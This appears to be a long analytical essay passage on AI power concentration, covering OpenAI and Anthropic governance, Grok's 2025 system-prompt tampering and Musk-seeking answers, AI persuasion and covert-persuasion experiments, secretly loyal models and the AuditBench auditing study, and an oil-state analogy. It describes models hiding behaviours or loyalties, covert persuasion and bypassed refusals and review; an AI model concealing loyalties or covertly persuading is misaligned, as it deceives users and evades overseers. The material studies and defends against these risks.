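A company has no army, though, and its leaders could not rule a country just by owning a good model. Most developers also depend on outside suppliers of compute. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy roughly $800 billion worth from them, by Mowshowitz's count. An executive working with a head of state would face fewer of these obstacles than one acting alone.

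### OpenAI's board, before and after 2023

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. After he came back, most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

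The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last, because the company was worth little without its staff. People's reluctance to obey, which had defeated a leader in Seoul, rescued one at OpenAI. If AI did most of the research, a mass resignation would be a much weaker threat. A board could then remove a popular leader more easily, provided the models and data centres kept working for whoever it appointed. But a leader could also ignore employees who objected to an order.

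Directors may also know very little about what their company is doing. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company, but under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director.

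Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would partly be supervising themselves. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

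### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), with 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock. The buyers got very little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describe the arrangement below.

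| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
| Seven founders (one share, held jointly) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | When fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days |
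| Other employees | Certain limited matters | No fixed date |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% of the vote on general matters | No fixed date |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Their shares generally gain votes if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer |

The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which gives the seven roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and could do so without losing the joint vote. Any four of the seven can direct that vote, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If no majority of the founders agrees, the joint vote follows the ordinary shareholders' votes. The arrangement lasts until fewer than three founders are left, so two people,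 a majority of the last three, could eventually direct just over half the votes.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Its trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors.

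Outsiders can't easily tell how secure the trust's position is. Before the offering, shareholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities in several share classes agreed, according to the pseudonymous writer loops in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). But loops suspected that the trust's founding agreement provided another way to dissolve it, and neither Anthropic nor the trust had published that agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also describes the trust's rules as undisclosed. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, though the trust would run the company once enough founders had left.

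### An order to withhold a model

A laboratory's chief executive might order that only twelve chosen employees can use a new model that is far better than anything on sale. The official reason would be that the model is too dangerous to release. The order would probably be legal, and it might even be right. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview, although it shared that model with outside organisations.

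At Anthropic, the engineers who trained the model would know about the order immediately, but the directors might not. According to loops, the company has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but keeping a model inside the company probably does not count as a transfer. If so, the directors and trustees would depend on the chief executive or an employee to tell them. It is also unclear whether the decision belongs to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

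Once the directors knew, they could meet within a day or two and overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The trust appoints four of the seven directors, which is enough if all four agree. But when loops described the board in October, one of those four seats had been empty since May. If the remaining directors had split three to three, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so he might have been able to uphold his own order. The casting vote would still matter today if it survived the public offering and the trust let a seat stay empty.

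If the trust's own directors supported the order, the trustees could replace them, but the long vacancy suggests that finding good replacements might take months. Meanwhile, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The events at OpenAI show how strongly employees may side with a leader they like.

At OpenAI, more people would probably find out early. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of new models, though the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the models are safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff. These reviewers work for the company, so they would still have to be willing to take their concerns to the foundation.

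The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power helps little here, because the chief executive is not releasing anything. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, which might cover access inside the company. If that failed, Kolter could ask the foundation's board to replace the company's directors, or the existing directors could dismiss Altman as abruptly as their predecessors did in 2023. The legal steps might take only days, but the result would again depend on whether staff and investors accepted the change.

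OpenAI can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so most of the delay would come from finding out about the secret model and deciding whether to stop it. If that model made research ten times as fast, a three-week delay would give the twelve employees about seven months of progress at the normal rate.

### Outside checks

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

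An auditor could discover the order to withhold a model if it received a list of every model the company had trained and a record of who had used each one, but could easily miss it if the company chose which documents to share. The companies will also hire their own auditors, who may not want to lose the client. A company that broke its promise might anger the government, which can be expensive, as Anthropic learned in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a court can't enforce a commitment that is only voluntary.

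Safety cases are voluntary too, at least for OpenAI, which has introduced them as company policy. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases usually address whether the model might misbehave. For a secret model, the company would also have to show that the people with access could not misuse it. It might claim, for example, that nobody can run the model without a second team seeing the records, and support this by having staff try to run it unnoticed. A chief executive could drop this requirement if it were only company policy, but not lawfully if a regulator had imposed it.

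California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Employees who work on such risks can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and the developer may not punish them for it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

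The law's definition of catastrophe matters more than the size of the fine. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. Keeping a model secret to gain power does not obviously qualify. An engineer outside the risk teams would also have weaker protection for reporting the secrecy. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, so it would not help much if the order to keep the model secret was legal.

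Employees also have to be willing to use such protections. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

Anthropic's shareholders have their own legal remedy. Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation (about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price) sue to make the directors balance the interests they are supposed to. But judges give directors a lot of freedom, and people who own no shares can't sue under this rule. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. OpenAI's agreement with California may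 be easier to enforce, since the attorney general supervises charities and can take them to court.

A duty to report strong internal models could close much of this gap. The developer would have to notify the trust or the foundation, and an outside auditor, before anyone used such a model. This would also help outsiders notice a runaway lead. Whistleblower law could then protect any employee or contractor who reported a model the developer had hidden. The companies could adopt the reporting duty themselves, but only a legislature could stop a later chief executive from abandoning it.

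### Whether founder control protects the mission

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Investors who cannot outvote the founders cannot make them abandon a costly safeguard. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to turn down such an offer. The founders' vote adds to that protection, and their pledge to give away most of their stock leaves them with less to gain from a sale.

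The same vote protects the founders if their judgement is bad. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, warned of a Silicon Valley "bubble" in which people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. Such people could withhold a model from everybody else and believe they were acting responsibly.

Investors would often object to such an order, because a company earns nothing from selling a model if nobody can buy it. Founder control therefore helps a company resist investor pressure to release a dangerous model too early, but it also weakens investor pressure against keeping a model for insiders. Investors would not be a dependable check, though, because they might want the company to keep the model secret if using it privately to speed up research promised larger profits later.

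A time limit on the founders' vote could preserve much of its benefit. For example, the vote might expire after seven years unless the trust renewed it. This would protect the founders from investors while the company made its early decisions about powerful models, but they would eventually have to persuade people outside their group to keep them in control. The founders would probably have to agree to the change, since they hold most of the votes.

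## Grok and its owner's views: hidden loyalties and control of information

Whoever controls an AI company can influence what its models tell people, and could use them to change what the public believes. In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. A model working inside companies and ministries could also secretly serve its owner, or anyone else who had tampered with it, and this would be harder to notice.

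### Grok in 2025

Developers give a chatbot instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction on their own initiative and that reviewers had missed it.

On 14 May Grok started raising "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, sinus treatments and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to prevent changes without review,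 publish Grok's prompts and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

The July behaviour was harder to notice because the answers looked ordinary, but Grok 4 showed users a log of its reasoning and searches, and several people spotted Musk's name in it. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports a similar result on the first attempt. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported, Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". Questions about abortion and immigration also led to searches for Musk's views, but a question about the best type of mango did not, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4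 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. The model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk thought in order to match the company. xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

### Intended and unintended bias

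The explanation is plausible. Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier after reading the prompt, which did not mention Musk and contained an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Grok's behaviour was also erratic, whereas a deliberate instruction to follow Musk would probably have worked more consistently. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length. In response to another user's one-word question, it looked for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". But outsiders could read only the prompt, not the training data, so they could not rule out that somebody had trained the model to favour Musk.

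The May change was deliberate, whoever made it, and xAI has also changed Grok's politics as company policy. In September 2025 The New York Times analysed thousands of Grok's answers and reported that updates had made them more conservative on many issues, often in line with Musk's own views. Several updates came shortly after Musk had complained about an answer. In July, for example, the company told Grok to be "politically incorrect". Before that update, Grok had said it needed more data to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but afterwards it blamed the left. The company withdrew the instruction after Grok praised Hitler, then restored it later that month. An owner can evidently change a popular chatbot's politics within days and doesn't need to do it secretly.

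Models can also have political leanings that nobody chose. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The researchers asked for a single name and sent the question through the interface that software developers use. The consumer apps declined to answer, although Parikh later got around those refusals with simple prompts.

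*Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (Begeek, 2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access, so its recommendations seem to have depended heavily on the sources it found. This kind of test can't show whether the company intended the result. A voter who follows the recommendation is affected either way, but intent matters for prevention because reviewing the model's instructions won't reveal the bias if nobody wrote a biased instruction.

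### How persuasive AI can be

A biased chatbot gives its owner power only if it changes people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

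People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards its position than people who had chatted about something non-political. Random members of the public moved their partners 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved theirs 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

The AI seems to have won by writing much more than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. After the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to human length and speed, the two tied. Conversations that contained more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Among participants who had each received a £1 bonus, it increased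 the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some developers' models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such differences to help whoever can afford the best models. Even if every campaign used the same model, the developer would gain influence by deciding which positions the model would argue for. But cheap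 persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants were in conversations meant to persuade them, whereas most people use chatbots for other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own assistant and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups kept an ordinary assistant, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

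The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason was that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. But users who did receive the covert arguments still changed their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. The covert arguments were shorter, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one.

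The lasting difference is smaller than the comparison suggests, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If that 21-point effect faded in the same proportion as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 3 points would remain after several months.

These results make it less likely that a company could quietly swing an electorate by adding a hidden instruction to its chatbot. Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

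A small effect could still decide a close election. If 40% of voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.8 percentage points. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in elections than on views on basic income, because voters' opinions are firmer. Chatbots also have few opportunities to sway voters. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

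### Where hidden influence might work better

An owner who could also choose what people talk about would have more opportunities to influence their opinions. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented either a favourable view of it or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion about half as much as the open conversation on basic income, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Musk's company runs X, where people argue about politics every day, as well as Grok and an AI-generated encyclopedia called Grokipedia.

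Neither study tested the effect of leaving facts out. A chatbot that never mentions a corruption scandal doesn't have to change users' minds about it, and users who haven't heard of the scandal have no reason to suspect bias. Researchers could test this by having an assistant omit certain facts for some users, then asking all users what they know. Omission might work well for new or obscure events but badly for those that friends and newspapers are discussing.

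The experiments also took place in a world with many sources of information. Dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid obvious bias. That reason would disappear if one assistant were far better than the rest, or if a government allowed only one. Friends would then be less able to correct one another, because they would all have heard the same account.

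The most important gap may concern officials. Voters seldom ask chatbots about politics, but a minister with an AI adviser asks about policy every day and wants long, detailed answers. Those are close to the conditions in which AI was most persuasive. The AI's owner would need to influence only a few hundred officials. The owner might not need to change their opinions at all if the AI also drafted their letters, ranked their job applicants and chose which reports they saw.

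### Models that secretly serve someone

Governments already use these models for sensitive work. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Grok is one of four AI systems supporting operations on classified networks. A model like that could have a loyalty unknown to the people who run, use or inspect it. An AI that shortlists officers for promotion, for example, might favour one politician's allies for years. Opponents would not know to object, as they could if a leader openly demanded an army of machines loyal to the presidency.

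If xAI's explanation is right, Grok's searches in July 2025 were not a secret loyalty, because nobody deliberately built in the behaviour. No secret loyalty in a commercial model is publicly known. But Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, treat the episode as a warning, because a widely used model consulted one person's views with no advance notice to its users. They also point out that researchers have already built experimental models with secret loyalties. Testing a model from the outside can miss such a loyalty.

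Kwon and colleagues consider the threat serious because the usual checks depend on people knowing about the problem. If a company stated in its published rules that its model favours the company's owner, customers could leave, journalists could complain and legislators could act. None of them can respond to a hidden loyalty, so Kwon and colleagues argue that technical researchers must find ways to detect it.

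They think secret loyalties can be addressed because a loyalty has to be to somebody. An AI that develops harmful aims by accident could have almost any goal, but investigators looking for a secret loyalty can test whether a model treats particular people, companies or states differently from comparable ones. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as the heads of AI companies and senior officials in powerful states, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones, mostly technical staff. Finding a loyalty may also reveal who is responsible, and that person can then be dismissed or prosecuted. Dismissal and prosecution work less well against a foreign state, which can send someone else.

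*AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders and terrorists among those who might tamper with a model, and rates states and insiders as the most technically capable. Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI projects, especially once AI has replaced their employees. A hidden loyalty could then spread as each generation of AI helped build the next, and eventually reach the military.

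### What auditors can find

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI auditor finds hidden behaviour in other models. The researchers built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually not admit to when asked. Models with the "secret loyalty" behaviour subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Other behaviours included flattering users and opposing AI regulation. The auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

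The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which automatically tried a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped in some cases but were less effective overall. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had built the models.

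Some behaviours were much harder to find than others, so an auditor that doesn't know what it is looking for needs several methods. Repeating an audit would not necessarily help. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor identified a hidden concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one set of models it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Adding a tool that reads a model's internal activity raised that to 8, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

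A real audit would be harder in some ways. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates are of little use for estimating how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. Real auditors would also need to convince a company or a court, and one correct guess out of ten would not be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their way of building the models may have made the behaviours easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

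In other ways the test was harder than necessary. The auditor was a small model, and it could not look at the training data or interview the people who had built the models it audited. It also had to consider every kind of hidden behaviour. An investigator with a list of 25 possible beneficiaries could compare how a model treats each of them with how it treats similar people or states. AuditBench did not test this approach, so it is unknown how much it would improve the results.

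### How to expose or prevent hidden influence

Publishing a chatbot's instructions takes little effort and has already helped. Willison could see that Grok's prompt did not mention Musk, so attention turned to the model's own reasoning, and everyone could read xAI's correction. But a published prompt is useful only if it is complete. Begeek reports that in October 2026 Convovo's researchers found additional instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. A law could require companies to publish every standing instruction and let an inspector compare the published version with the one in use. Some instructions would need to be exempt from publication, such as those that help a model recognise requests for weapons, but the inspector could read them in private.

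Published behaviour rules would cover more than the prompt. If a developer promised that its model would treat its owner like any other public figure, anyone could test the promise by asking the same questions about the owner and a rival executive. A company can adopt such a rule immediately, and its owner can drop it just as quickly, but people would notice. The rule would also apply to unintended bias, because the test depends on how the model behaves, regardless of who caused it.

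Requiring several people to approve changes to a model's instructions or training works best against a rogue employee. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but one person could bypass it. A stronger system would refuse to run a change until a second person had approved it, and would keep a record that nobody could edit. Such a system would be much weaker against a chief executive who could dismiss the reviewers. At least one reviewer should therefore answer to someone other than the chief executive, such as the independent bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company should send copies of the records to an outside auditor. A leader could still abolish the system, but the auditor would notice that the records had stopped arriving.

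Auditors need access to those records as well as to the model. If the records show that someone added political material to the training data the night before release, an investigator has a lead, which the auditor in AuditBench lacked. This access would expose trade secrets, so companies are unlikely to grant it fully unless the law requires it or a large customer insists. Defence ministries are well placed to insist, because they buy the models and have the most to lose. For public chatbots, Velez and colleagues recommend a simpler check, in which independent auditors repeatedly ask the same questions to see whether the answers become more political. It requires no help from the company, but it might miss a bias that appears only in conversations with certain users.

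Competing models provide a check that no single company controls. A government could have models from three companies review the same software or accounts, and investigate when the models disagree. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this should work because someone who tampers with one company's model will probably not have tampered with the others. If each model independently had a 5% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that all three had one would be 1 in 8,000. Even then, they would have to serve the same actor to protect one another.

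Disagreement between models is most useful when somebody can check the answer. If one model approves a payment and two others find that the invoice is false, an accountant can settle the matter. When Grok recommends the Republican and GPT the Democrat, their disagreement doesn't show which of them is biased, or whether both are. Cross-checking also fails if one actor has tampered with every leading model, or if one company's AI is so far ahead that the others cannot follow its work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers such a lead more likely than not. Governments would then have to compare the leader's newest model with its older ones, which might share the same loyalty.

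## Oil states: governments that do not need their citizens' labour

Kuwait's government expects oil to supply 79% of its revenue in the 2026–27 financial year, according to the newspaper Okaz. It taxes its citizens very little, pays many of them a salary, and has ruled without an elected parliament since May 2024. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that AI could put other governments in a similar position. If AI companies supplied most of a country's output and tax revenue, its government would lose its material reason to educate its people, enrich them or listen to them, even if nobody staged a coup or tampered with a model.

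### The argument from oil

Drago and Laine argue that governments build schools, roads and courts partly because more productive citizens pay more tax. If AI replaced most workers, spending on schools would no longer raise tax revenue, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people's work. Such countries tend to have slower growth, more poverty or worse government than others, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Drago and Laine suggest watching government accounts for signs that AI is having the same effect. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

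Dependence on resources is a limited warning sign. Norway and the Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, but Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Dictatorships with similar resource income also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, whereas infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's record contradicts *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, which claims that most Omanis live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference between the two countries to the threat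 of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power in 1970, so he had a reason to spend on his people even though he did not need their taxes.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government funded by AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. (China's 2022 protests suggest that surveillance cannot do this yet.) They also give two reasons to expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. An oil state needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI could do that work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

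### Whether oil hinders democracy

The best-known statistical evidence comes from *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), which compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross tested whether a state's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy rating (from 0 to 10) five years later. The analysis allowed for income, religion, OECD membership, the state's earlier rating and worldwide trends.

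A state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals did similar damage, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and brings the government relatively little money. Oil also did less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

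Comparing oil states with other countries may miss other differences between them. The Gulf states, for instance, had hereditary rulers before they had oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Ross acknowledges in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, with data going back to 1800. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight of the countries, rose and fell together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

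Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that oil states had become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but that countries without oil had gone much further, a difference that is hidden when only oil states are studied. The long time span also hides a change in who received the profits from oil. Foreign companies took much of them until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

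Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without it democratised more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also found this effect when they compared countries with their own past, but its size is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they assumed the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed 1984.

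The nationalisations matter for the comparison with AI because oil strengthened rulers only once the money reached them. If AI companies kept most of their profits or moved them abroad, a government could lose its income from taxing wages and collect little from AI to replace it. The companies would then gain the independence that oil gave governments.

Later research mostly supports a link between oil and dictatorship, though not everywhere. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied by region and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies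 while major oil producers, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Some of the disagreement disappears if a steady income matters more than a sudden windfall. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) suggests that a dictator may need several years of high revenue to build up savings and a network of loyal supporters. A study that looks for a change in democracy the year after oil income rises would then find little change.

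The same review finds much better evidence that oil keeps dictatorships in power than that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Some studies conclude that oil makes democracies more stable. If AI revenue worked like oil revenue, the danger would be clearer in China than in the United States.

### Norway and Kuwait

When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. It also had a capable civil service, reliable courts and critical news media, according to Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry. It now has a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

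Kuwait found oil in 1938, more than twenty years before it became independent. Research cited by Ross concludes that the discovery made its rulers less accountable to the merchant class. Kuwait later had an elected National Assembly that could question ministers, which was unusual in the Gulf, but the emir dissolved it in 2024. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 the Court of Cassation sentenced several former members to between one and three years in prison. The charges included challenging the emir's powers and spreading false news. Some of the cases began when politicians and activists criticised compulsory finger and face scans. The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that the government had approved those amendments in August.

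Kuwait's government still supports its citizens financially. Its draft budget forecasts 12.8 billion dinars of oil revenue and 26 billion of spending, Taha, Alaa El-Din and Al Gebaly report. Okaz puts salaries and similar payments at 15.8 billion and subsidies at about 4 billion, together roughly three-quarters of spending. Kuwait is therefore poor evidence that rentier states let their people starve, but it does show that people can have a comfortable income and very little political power.

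That income is not secure either. Kuwait's budget assumes an oil price of $57 a barrel and would balance only at $90.50. The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* (2026) describes pressure for new taxes and for changes to health care and education. Kuwaitis will have no elected parliament through which to oppose these measures.

There is some evidence that Norway did better because its institutions came before its oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries had peaked, with a weighted mix of countries that had similar histories but had not had the same oil shock. On average, democracy ended up 8% lower than in the comparison, but India and Colombia, which were already very democratic, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied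 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they did not control for earlier institutions, which suggests that those institutions may explain part of the apparent effect of oil.

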